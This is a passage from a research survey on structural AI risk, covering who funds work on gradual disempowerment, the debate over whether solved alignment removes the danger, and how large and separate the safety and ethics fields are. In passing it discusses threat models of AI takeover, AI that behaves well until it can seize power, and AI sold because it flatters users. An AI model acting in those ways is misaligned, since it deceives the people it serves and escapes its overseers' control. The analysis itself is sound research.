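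They use the tools a theorist of structural risk would use, but their purpose is to keep AI systems doing what people intend. Even if we had a rule that made an agent serve its owner honestly, we wouldn't know what happens to workers whose employers all own such agents.

Other countries contribute smaller sums. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR funds four more projects under the Alignment Project, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible extension. Their methods include game theory. Jedlička's Czech government funding suggests that researchers can get ordinary national grants for work on the subject without a special call for proposals.

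The government programmes haven't been very steady. When AISI announced the 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began with small grants. According to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, it planned to award 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each in 2025, so the round could have cost at most $2.5 million. Doctoral students could apply. Anthropic also offered $5,000 in Claude credits and asked recipients to share their findings within six months.

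In June 2026 Anthropic announced a $200 million fund for research on AI's economic impact. WTOP's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026) describes the fund as part of a package that included a policy framework for unemployment at 5 percent, at 10 percent, and at an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Unemployment was 4.3 percent at the time.

The new Economic Futures Research Fund will mostly make grants of $5 million to $30 million, which would support between seven and forty projects. It won't directly fund anything below $1 million, and individuals must apply through an institution. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) explains that the company found many small grants hard to manage. It asks recipients to publish what they learn at key milestones, because early results may be more useful than complete ones that arrive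 too late.

Some of the proposed studies would be hard to fund any other way. One is a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands its best retraining programmes to see whether they still work when thousands of people need them at once. Another would guarantee displaced workers jobs in roles such as teaching support or community health. A third would pay people enough to live on, and for much longer than earlier trials did, while tracking family stability and civic participation as well as spending and hours worked. This should reveal more about life after work than the earlier trials did, although participants would still know the payments would eventually end.

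To its credit, Anthropic also wants research on taxes that could fall on its own business, including taxes on computing power and on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. But the fund grew out of the company's policy framework, and none of the fund's five priorities covers breaking up AI companies or limiting what their leaders can do with the models. Funded researchers can answer freely, but Anthropic has chosen most of the questions.

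On 18 October Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. The company could add another 2 percent each time its value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline. The plan resembles the Future of Humanity Institute's windfall clause, but Anthropic's board will decide whether to make the later additions. Anthropic will own the fund outright and hasn't yet explained how it will govern it.

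OpenAI gives mostly through the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2025 the foundation received a 26 percent stake in OpenAI, then worth about $130 billion. It gave out only $7.6 million in 2024 but plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) also reports a longer-term pledge of $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", which here mainly means safer models, protection for young users and preparation for biological threats.

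The OpenAI Foundation has a separate budget for work on the economy. In May 2026 it committed an initial $250 million to research on the labour market, help for displaced workers and new ways to share the gains from AI. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*, the foundation is interested in AI simulations of how economies might evolve, and it will run some programmes itself. It said it would announce the first of these programmes later in the year.

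The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million from the foundation, an average of about $307,000 each. They provide local services, art or journalism, not research on structural risk. They can spend the money as they like and needn't use any OpenAI product, or any AI at all. Anthropic's scheme for placing fellows in nonprofits is more closely tied to its business. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will get $10,000 each and free credits to use Claude.

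### The price of taking it

OpenAI told Business Today that its contribution to the Alignment Project doesn't influence which projects AISI picks and only lets AISI support more of them. This is a good arrangement, and it seems to reassure people who might otherwise refuse the money. One recipient is LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build a safer kind of AI system. But OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the pool, so if AISI wants another round of the same size, it has some reason to keep the company happy.

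Critics doubt that gifts can make up for what the companies do in their main business. Observer's coverage of the OpenAI Foundation's plans mentions fears about energy use, jobs and mental health while OpenAI races to dominate its industry. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's fund by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. Musk runs a rival company, but he has a point. Shareholders can vote and sell their shares, whereas the beneficiaries of a company's fund depend on what its managers decide to give.

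Anthropic has promised that the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political campaigns, but the promise covers only the fund. The company itself has given $40 million to the advocacy group Public First Action, so it may be funding a researcher's study of a policy while also spending money on related politics.

Recipients rarely criticise a funder in public, so their statements about funders are weak evidence either way. ESSEC's notice about its Schmidt Sciences grant repeats the funder's description of itself almost word for word, but press offices often do this and it proves nothing about the research. The publication terms matter more, and a grant that lets economists publish an unwelcome result without the company's approval would do more to protect their independence than any statement about it.

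### Structural risk under other names

| Funder | Money | Words it uses | Nearest structural idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million pledged | Communities' collective power | Power concentration |
| Schmidt Sciences | Over $3 million in the first round | Worker displacement and adjustment | The first stage of the intelligence curse |
| AISI, systemic grants | £4 million, planned to reach £8.5 million | Systemic AI safety, resilience | Accumulative risk |
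| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Incentives and equilibrium outcomes | Harm from interacting AI systems |
| Anthropic | $200 million | Worker stakes, income support | The intelligence curse |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million for work on the economy | Sharing economic gains | The intelligence curse |

AISI's systemic grants have the stated subject closest to structural AI risk and count as dedicated work on that basis, although many of the projects shifted towards studying ordinary failures. Humanity AI is a borderline case because it focuses on who holds power over AI and rarely discusses how AI might affect people's power over everything else. The other programmes fund related work.

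Almost all of these funders pay only for studies of whether people will have jobs, incomes or a share of the profits. Drago and Laine also fear that governments might stop listening to citizens whose work they no longer need. Anthropic's plan to measure civic participation among people on a long-term income touches on this political question, but it can only show whether recipients still vote in a country where most other people still have jobs.

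The grant terms also exclude some of the cheapest dedicated research. Raymond Douglas's list of projects includes a study of how the British aristocracy lost its power without a fight, which a historian could do for perhaps $100,000. The study has no community to lead it and no workplace in which to run an experiment, and its budget is at most a tenth of the minimum Anthropic will fund.

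## Would solving alignment remove the danger?

Governments have put much more money into alignment than into research on AI's wider effects on society. That would be a sensible response to structural risk if solving alignment also removed most of that risk. Some alignment researchers think it would, in which case structural risk hardly needs its own field. Kulveit's group thinks solving alignment is necessary but not enough to remove the danger.

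Part of the dispute is about what "solved" means. In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit accepts that the danger would disappear if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. But he thinks the danger would remain if "solved" has its usual meaning, that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well.

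### The case that it would

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposes giving everyone an AI representative that is loyal to its user and competitive with other people's. It would invest its user's savings and warn them if, for example, shareholders were losing control of a company. Greenblatt thinks this would mostly solve the problem if people got their representatives while they still had power.

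The idea relies on what alignment researchers call strategy stealing. If a family owns a millionth of the world's wealth and its AI invests as well as anyone else's, the family should keep about that share, however rich the world becomes.

Greenblatt wants a rule or norm that AI companies must let outside firms retrain their models, so that these firms can compete to make the most loyal representatives. Regulators have done something similar in telecoms by separating networks from the services that run on them. He also favours frequent model releases and public demonstrations, so that people understand what is coming. He gives low priority to open-source AI, and to tools that make people working with AI more productive, because businesses already have strong reasons to build such tools. That counts against Drago's company, Workshop Labs. Drago's co-author Laine replied that these tools depend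 more on particular inventors than Greenblatt assumes, and that computers would be much harder to use if Steve Jobs had never lived.

Greenblatt spent only about an hour and a half on the post and worries more about misaligned AI. He doubts that everyone would lose power, but finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with most of it.

There are doubts within Forethought too. Soon after it launched, someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether plans to avoid gradual disempowerment were within its scope. A staff member said they were and that opinions in the team varied, but gave three reasons for being less convinced. The staff member thought people would probably see the bad scenarios coming and stop them, especially with advanced AI to help. The likelier scenarios seemed "alien" and not particularly bad. And where the outcome was bad, it would be very hard to steer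 history away from it.

The second reason is somewhat persuasive. A medieval farmer might find our lives alien and wrongly conclude that they are bad. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud doesn't insist that the future resemble the present, but he wants people to choose it rather than drift into it through competition.

The questioner replied to the first reason that AI safety researchers had already been too optimistic about companies putting safety ahead of competition. Seeing a problem also isn't enough when each company or country does better by carrying on. This is a good answer, though it doesn't show that agreement is impossible. The staff member thought the scenario's main practical lesson was that it might be better for a single project, perhaps shared by several countries, to build AGI. That would reduce competition, but it would also create the kind of monopoly that Forethought's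 coup researchers fear.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* looks more closely at who would lose power. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the people who own them. A state could tax AI, give each citizen a sum from the revenue, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns, so their income wouldn't depend on yearly payments. The dozens of people who run the leading companies and countries could ask a truthful AI where competition was taking them, and they would have selfish reasons to strike a deal. The writer guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

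### The case that it would not

Kulveit (2025) responds to Greenblatt in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Kulveit's group had recommended AI delegates in its own paper, and he still thinks they would help a little. But he argues that companies and governments would have AI too, and could afford more of it. Someone who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but a clever opponent can outwit human lawyers. If a cheap personal model faced the company's most expensive one, Kulveit would expect the company to win.

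A company's AI systems could also share information and act together, while a million personal ones would each serve someone with different aims. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state committed to strengthening its citizens. That would be hard to achieve, since his own theory predicts that governments will lose their reasons to serve citizens.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what a representative could do for a labourer with no savings whom robots outperform at everything. This seems to me the most serious objection. Strategy stealing preserves someone's existing share of wealth, and this worker's main asset was his labour. He still has a vote, and a representative could urge him to use it early. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise an effective protest.

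Legal ownership may not help much either. Kulveit points out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say over them. Another commenter replied that English kings didn't lose their power gradually. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent AI takeover. The reply weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that legal owners would keep real control of businesses they no longer understood.

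### One firm, two accounts

80,000 Hours' guide *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a hypothetical board that goes against its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet, because the AI had a far better business strategy. Suppose a supermarket chain's AI recommends replacing 40 staffed shops with automated warehouses, but the directors would rather keep the shops. The AI is perfectly aligned, so it tells them honestly that keeping the shops would cut the company's value by a fifth, and it will keep them open if the directors insist.

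On the first view, the directors are still in charge. They understand the choice, and if they close the shops, the extra profit goes to shareholders, who are people. The directors can let the AI make as much money as possible and still decide what to do with the money. Giving up the right to overrule the AI would be foolish, and their own AI advisers would tell them so.

On the second view, the directors keep that right, but if they use it to save the shops, investors move their money to a rival that always follows its AI. After a few such losses, the shareholders choose directors who don't interfere. People then no longer make the decisions that matter, even though every AI has obeyed its owner.

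Much depends on whether keeping people in charge costs a company money once or every year. If the board overrules its AI once and the company ends up worth 80% as much as its rival, it stays at 80% as long as both then grow at the same rate. If the board takes the same loss every year, the company is worth about 11% as much as its rival after ten years. Greenblatt's side expects keeping people in charge to cost little with aligned AI, because the AI can compete as hard as any other and still leave its owners the final say over the proceeds. Kulveit's side expects the cost to recur, because in a fast market even waiting for a person to decide loses business.

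Aligned AI would probably do a lot to protect people who already own or run something, but it would do much less for everyone else, such as cashiers. It would therefore do more to reduce the danger that nobody is in control than the danger that only a few people are.

Researchers who study coups think reliably obedient AI could increase the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people with a monopoly on aligned AGI could take control covertly or manipulate everyone else into accepting them as leaders, and that it is plausible that nobody can be trusted with that much power.

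### Whether alignment would last

The first view also assumes that alignment will stay solved. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, tests a related hope, that people and AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. In the model, the two sides bargain over a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of them to live as well as they did before AI, and that this quarter is also enough to sustain the work they do for the AI. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up that quarter only if it would lose more than a quarter of its output without them. Once it can produce over 75 percent of its full output alone, no bargain leaves both sides better off, unless people can impose heavy losses on it.

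The bargaining argument seems to be about AI with goals of its own, which solving alignment would rule out. But Mohseni notes that if AI is only a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. The same argument could then apply to ordinary people bargaining with the owners of AI, who might need them as little as an AI with its own goals would.

Mohseni also finds that if AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalises the misaligned ones, for example by developers retiring them or customers leaving. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly concludes that alignment established through human control can erode once the control ends, and erodes faster the more generations of AI there are per human generation. Both results depend on assumptions about how AI would spread, not on observations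 of real systems. If they are right, alignment would be necessary, as Greenblatt's side holds, but institutions would have to maintain it, which is closer to Kulveit's position.

### Shared people and money

Many of the people in this debate, including Duvenaud and Kulveit's group, work on both alignment and structural risk. Duvenaud has called gradual disempowerment "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem", partly because an AI loyal to one person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem of disempowerment for them.

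He thinks the risk of an AI behaving well until it can seize power is still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment is much less "shovel-ready", meaning it has fewer projects a funder could pay for immediately. He doesn't argue that money should simply move from one subject to the other.

The Alignment Project's grant for mechanism design shows that some alignment money is already open to economists. But ACS had trouble paying for experiments in which various AI systems bargained and looked for compromises, the work that bears most directly on Greenblatt's proposal. In June 2025 Kulveit wrote that his group had cut this work to almost nothing because it needed a lot of engineering and computing and had no funding. If cheap models did about as well as expensive ones in such experiments, Kulveit's case against representatives would be much weaker. If they kept losing, Greenblatt would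 have to explain how everyone could get a representative as good as a large company's.

### What the evidence shows so far

The first view holds only if people act on what AI tells them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, ran an experiment in spring 2024 with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each person divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, saw either a risky or a cautious recommendation from an AI, and could then change their choice. A performance bonus gave them a reason to take the task seriously.

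The final choices reflected about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations. Four in five participants changed something, and most of those moved towards the AI's suggestion, about halfway on average. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. People who wrongly thought their own portfolio was better moved less towards the AI's, but the experiment can't show that their belief was the reason.

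So people listen to AI, but only partly, and this advice required little sacrifice. To act on a warning about disempowerment, people would have to give something up, and it would work only if many others did the same. Kulveit's side should become more optimistic if a trial showed that rival groups usually stop a profitable habit after an AI warns them that it will hurt them all.

Even if alignment is solved, people may also not get honest warnings. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell that kind, and eventually even the companies' own leaders have no truthful AI to consult. The writer found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, since employees would have strong reasons to want the truth. The study of Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?* offers some support for the scenario, because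 users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment.

There is less evidence on whether firms keep human checks that cost them money. Uber's disabled emergency brake suggests that some won't, but that is one case, and the danger was to other people. A better test would follow companies after a law requiring human approval expired. If most kept the approval step and lost few customers to rivals that dropped it, competitive pressure would look much weaker than Kulveit's argument requires. If they dropped it even though their directors privately wanted to keep it, Greenblatt's side would have to accept that understanding a problem isn't enough.

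Surveys of safety researchers show what they think is important, which is only weak evidence about who is right. The AI catastrophe that interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) described most often was a takeover by unaligned AI, though some stressed inequality, gradual disempowerment or collapsing institutions. *Expert Survey* asked 53 experts about the importance and tractability of 105 research areas, and some of the areas they rated most promising concerned early warning and monitoring. All 105 areas were technical, so the survey couldn't show whether the experts would rather fund work on institutions.

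A more recent survey suggests that priorities are changing. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees where the field should put more effort, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. 43 of them wanted more work on people using AI to take over, while the group leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. Only 15 percent picked technical safety research as one of up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. The question was about extra effort, and alignment already gets most of the money, so respondents may still think alignment is important.

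Kulveit objected that the attendees came from one circle, which he thought represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and that they had received memos promoting this topic. An organiser conceded that the memos could have had some effect but thought Kulveit was exaggerating it. The answers do suggest that many people in that circle expect aligned AI to leave a serious danger of a few people taking control. They are weaker evidence about Kulveit's own fear. It would help to ask the same people to assume alignment is solved and estimate separately the chance that most people lose their influence and the chance that everyone does.

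## Is the field small and new, or large and old under other names?

People who agree that structural risk needs work of its own still disagree about how much already exists. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* ranks problems higher if they are big, solvable and neglected, so its case for working on AI-driven power concentration rests partly on how few people do it. A labour economist could answer that scholars have studied since David Ricardo's time how machines reduce workers' income and influence.

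### The case that it is small

80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" trying to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration from AI. It says probably around 1,000 people work on alignment and control. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, the Future of Life Institute's $4 million programme, though it said more money was available privately.

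The "few dozen" figure was still on the website in September 2026, and it looks about right. The Future of Life Institute's programme supports 13 projects. If each involves two people, that makes 26, and the three to five people who probably work on the subject at Forethought bring the total to about 30. Including gradual disempowerment would add ACS Research and a handful of academics, for perhaps 40 or 50 people in all, many of them part-time.

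The estimate of 1,000 is probably too low by now. Forethought's baseline budget for 2026 is about $317,000 per full-time equivalent. At that rate, the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety work in 2025 would fund about 1,100 years of full-time work. The money employs fewer people than that at any one time, because some of it pays for computing and some is spread over several years. But Coefficient Giving committed about as much again in August 2026 alone, and it is only one funder.

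The claim about a single grant round is now true only if read narrowly. Two calls for proposals of about $10 million each have opened since, one from Astralis and Macroscopic Ventures and one from Humanity AI. The first is mainly about power between countries, and the second funds community projects and excludes pure research. Neither offers much for research on how a company head might gain unchecked power.

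The theories are also recent. Jedlička calls gradual scenarios a "new class" of ideas about existential risk and cites four accounts, all dated 2025, which makes them look slightly newer than they are. Kasirzadeh posted hers in January 2024, and Christiano's essay on slow failure dates from 2019.

### The case that it is large

80,000 Hours acknowledges that "lots of people" in governments, courts, universities and civil society work on power concentration in general. American law has restricted monopolies since 1890. Labour economists have measured automation's effects on wages for decades, and political scientists have long studied why some oil states neglect their citizens.

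Computer scientists have also studied parts of the problem. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected every paper from the two main AI ethics conferences, which both began in 2018. The 1,775 papers cover facial recognition, software that manages workers, the mistreatment of people who label data, and automated decisions that nobody can appeal. Someone who loses a job or a benefit through such a decision has lost some influence over their own life, whether or not the researcher calls it disempowerment.

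One survey suggests that many specialists already see the subject as theirs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on AI risk, nearly all with at least two years' experience. Among them, 127 listed the loss of human agency and autonomy as an area of expertise, slightly more than the 125 who listed AI that pursues its own goals. That is several times "a few dozen" from a single survey. But experts could name many areas, and this one would include a psychologist who studies how people rely on chatbots for everyday decisions, so the figure is better evidence of related work than of dedicated work.

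The old work differs from the new mainly in assuming that companies still need people. A study of warehouse software assumes that Amazon still needs warehouse workers, and a competition lawyer usually assumes that a monopolist still needs staff and customers. Kulveit's group asks what happens when those needs disappear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only the safety papers in their collection discussed what the world might be like after artificial general intelligence.

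Whether the field is small and new or large and old depends on the danger. Hardly anyone studied hidden loyalties in AI systems before the current researchers, because there were no such systems to study. Research on wages is old, with a large profession, long data series and Nobel prizes. Gradual disempowerment falls in between. Most of its subjects, including oil states and workers' bargaining power, have been studied for a long time, but few people had combined them to ask what would happen if AI removed the need for human labour everywhere at once.

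### The count, done both ways

At Forethought's cost per person, the Future of Life Institute's $4 million grant round would pay for 12.6 person-years of work, or about one for each of its 13 projects. Over three years, the longest period the institute offered, that would employ about four people at a time. If the programme spent $5.6 million, as a secondary database suggests, it would pay for about 18 person-years.

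The table adds the main funders of work on ethics, labour and society, using the same price throughout.

| Money added | Amount | Working years | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, power concentration | $4 million | 13 | 13 |
| Humanity AI, first grants and open call | $18 million | 57 | 69 |
| Schmidt Sciences, first AI at Work round | $3 million | 9 | 79 |
| AISI, first systemic safety grants | About $5 million (£4 million) | 16 | 95 |
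| Anthropic, economic research fund | $200 million | 631 | 725 |
| OpenAI Foundation, work on the economy | $250 million | 788 | 1,514 |

Adding money from the foundations and the British government raises the total about sevenfold, from 13 working years to 95. Adding the two AI companies' money raises it to about 1,500, which is more than the estimated number of people in alignment. If Humanity AI spends all $500 million its members pledged, the total doubles to about 3,000.

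The larger totals greatly overstate the size of the field. They are in working years, so 1,500 spread over five years would mean about 300 people at a time. Part of the OpenAI Foundation's money will help displaced workers directly, and some of the trials that Anthropic wants to fund would spend most of their budgets on payments to participants. The two companies account for 94 percent of the money in the table. Anyone who thinks their programmes mostly study job transitions, and not the loss of political influence, can reasonably exclude them and use the total of 95 working years.

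The total is also too low because universities pay professors whether or not they win grants, so the table leaves out most of the economists, lawyers and sociologists who have worked on these questions for years. Forethought's cost per person, which includes offices in Oxford and Berkeley, is also far higher than the cost of a doctoral student. Halving the cost per person would double every figure in the table.

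Different people will therefore use different totals. A donor who wants to know whether another researcher on AI-enabled coups would make a difference should use the smaller total of a few dozen, because the larger one includes labour economists, who can't audit a model for hidden loyalties. A new researcher on wages or surveillance should assume that the field is large and start by reading the existing research.

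The comparison between "a few dozen" and 1,000 is also a little unfair. 80,000 Hours counts everyone who works on alignment and control, a broad subject, but counts people who work on power concentration only if they focus on AI. A count of everyone whose work limits the power of governments and large companies would be far larger than 1,000, though it would be of little use to a donor.

### Whether the communities are separate

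If structural risk research is old work under new names, researchers who use the new names should be in contact with those who use the old ones. Two studies have tried to measure such contact for AI safety and AI ethics, but neither covers labour economics or law.

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They used a list of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms to find papers from twelve conferences, then used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. They scored each author by the balance of safety and ethics terms in that author's papers. Of the 20,690 authors they found, they analysed the 4,564 with at least two papers.

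Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties stay within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. About half would do so by chance, so the figure does reflect a real preference. But 51 percent of the authors they analysed had used terms from both the safety and ethics lists. The published figures for each camp (73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics) produce exactly 83.1 percent overall if there are only two camps, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either choice would make the camps look more separate than they are.

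Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people connect most co-author networks, so the result is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

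They also measured how many pairs of researchers were connected within five steps from co-author to co-author. Among safety–ethics pairs, 16.9 percent were connected, fewer than the 21.5 percent expected by chance. But only 15 percent of pairs within ethics were connected, so the ethics side may be several small communities rather than one camp.

Co-authorship shows who has worked together but not who reads whom, which is probably more important for a theory built from other people's findings. Kulveit and his co-authors cite Korinek and Stiglitz's paper on displaced workers, and Mitchell's group cites the study of Claude conversations that Duvenaud helped to supervise, but neither link would appear in a co-author network. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this limit, but they chose co-authorship partly because people cite papers for many reasons, including to criticize them.

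The keyword lists split terms related to structural risk between ethics ("job automation", "economic displacement" and "worker surveillance") and safety ("AI arms race" and "race to the bottom"). A paper about how competition pushes firms to replace their workers would probably contain both kinds and count as mixed. Only 609 of the 6,442 papers (9.5 percent) were mixed, and most of those were probably about something else.

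### What the papers say about each other

To study the papers' content, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added 1,780 safety papers to the ethics collection, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how far each one engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. Of these, 95.4 percent scored low on both. Of the other 163 papers, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns side by side, 59 built a real connection between them, and 32 attacked the other field's whole approach.

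Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only 1.5 percent of ethics papers attacked the safety field, though this was over four times the rate of attacks in the other direction. The two camps therefore quarrel much more in public than in their journals and conferences.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4 percent "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show refusal. An engineer who writes about making a robot cope with noisy sensors has no particular reason to discuss racial bias, yet she is counted the same way as someone who thinks ethics research is worthless. It would help to know how often papers in other neighbouring fields, such as labour economics and sociology, mention each other.

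The scores were also less certain than their decimal places suggest. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they were convinced. This was a sensible way to correct mistakes, but it means the later figures are not an independent check.

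Judging by their topics, the few papers that connect the fields give structural risk little attention. Nearly a third of these 59 papers deal with moral reasoning, typically the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Only about one in seven discusses a structural subject, how racing between developers or countries undermines safety. Among all 163 papers, just six consider whether many AI systems that are each safe could still do harm together.

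Kasirzadeh has an interest in the result because her theory of accumulative risk is an attempt to connect the two fields. She now lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind as affiliations. Roytburg is also at Carnegie Mellon, so much of the measurement of this divide comes from one university.

### Attempts to join the two

Accounts differ on whether the 2023 call to pause AI development gave the two camps a common cause. Roytburg and Miller cite "broad support" for the call as evidence that the camps agree on something. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that it outraged many AI ethics researchers. Some accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and others said the signatories were ignoring humanitarian and environmental harm. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, called a related statement on extinction risk "openly regulatory interference". DAIR's published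 reply to the pause letter also fits the account in *Measuring the Machine* better than Roytburg and Miller's.

The most visible attempt since then to bring safety and ethics together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a professional body that holds an annual conference. Roytburg and Miller welcome it but note that its call for papers still tends to sort the two into separate tracks. They would like sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both groups.

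The conference does attract a mixture of people. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people, most of them recruited through the conference's 2026 meeting. Among the respondents, 32 did technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on moral questions. They had spent an average of 4.4 years in the field, so most had entered it after the ethics conferences began. The technical researchers were less likely than the others to collaborate across disciplines and tended to value research with human participants less.

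This matters for structural risk because it is hard to find out whether people are losing influence without studying them. Bo and colleagues found wide agreement that the field needs more evidence from studies of people, and the most common obstacles were a lack of time, money and participants. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric", a problem that an index of disempowerment could also create. The respondents volunteered for a survey about human research and mostly came from a conference meant to unite the fields, so researchers in general are probably less open to such research.

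Roytburg and Miller end their bibliometric study by proposing a shared test that an AI model passes only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh end theirs by calling for research on how the two fields' remedies interfere with each other. In one case they cite, methods that reduced toxic speech from language models also biased the models against marginalised groups. Both ideas are good, but they concern how a model behaves, and even a fair and secure model could replace a whole department.

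Joint work on structural risk itself is scarcer. The 2024 taxonomy of systemic risks had authors from both sides, and the December 2025 workshop in San Diego had Kasirzadeh on its schedule alongside economists and company researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness track gave people with different values a say, but only over a small share of the grant money. None of this shows that the two camps have begun to plan research together.

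### Who is missing

Most of the people these studies reached live in rich Western countries. Of Bo and colleagues' respondents, 47.3 percent were in North America and 44.1 percent in Europe. Of their 17 interviewees, 11 were in North America, 5 in Europe and 1 in Asia. The larger expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had a slightly broader spread, but 167 of the 211 people who gave a region, or 79 percent, were still in North America or Europe. Asia, where most of the world's people live, had only 17, Oceania had 15, and Latin America and the Caribbean had three.

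These figures cover only the people the organisers could find. Both teams write in English, and Bo's team started from the attendees of one conference. They could easily miss a sociologist in São Paulo who publishes in Portuguese on delivery apps, or a Chinese economist who studies factory robots. The shares therefore reflect the network more than the world's research on automation and power.

None of the six organisations that 80,000 Hours names as interested in the problem is based in Asia. This gap matters most for questions about China, because arguments about competition between states depend on guesses about what the Chinese government would do. In 80,000 Hours' fictional scenario, fear of China persuades the American government to put AI development under a small council. Chinese researchers might know better whether their government would accept limits on automation if America did.

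The larger survey also included few experts from government or industry. Of the experts who named their type of organisation, 12 worked for governments and nine for companies that build the most advanced AI, together about 9 percent. Yet governments and AI companies will make most of the decisions that researchers in the field worry about.

Oil states are the main precedent for the intelligence curse, yet only six of the survey's experts were in the Middle East and two in Africa. Someone who has spent a career on public finance in Kuwait or Nigeria may know a lot about how a government treats people whose taxes it doesn't need. They would probably call the subject political economy, and neither survey was likely to reach them.
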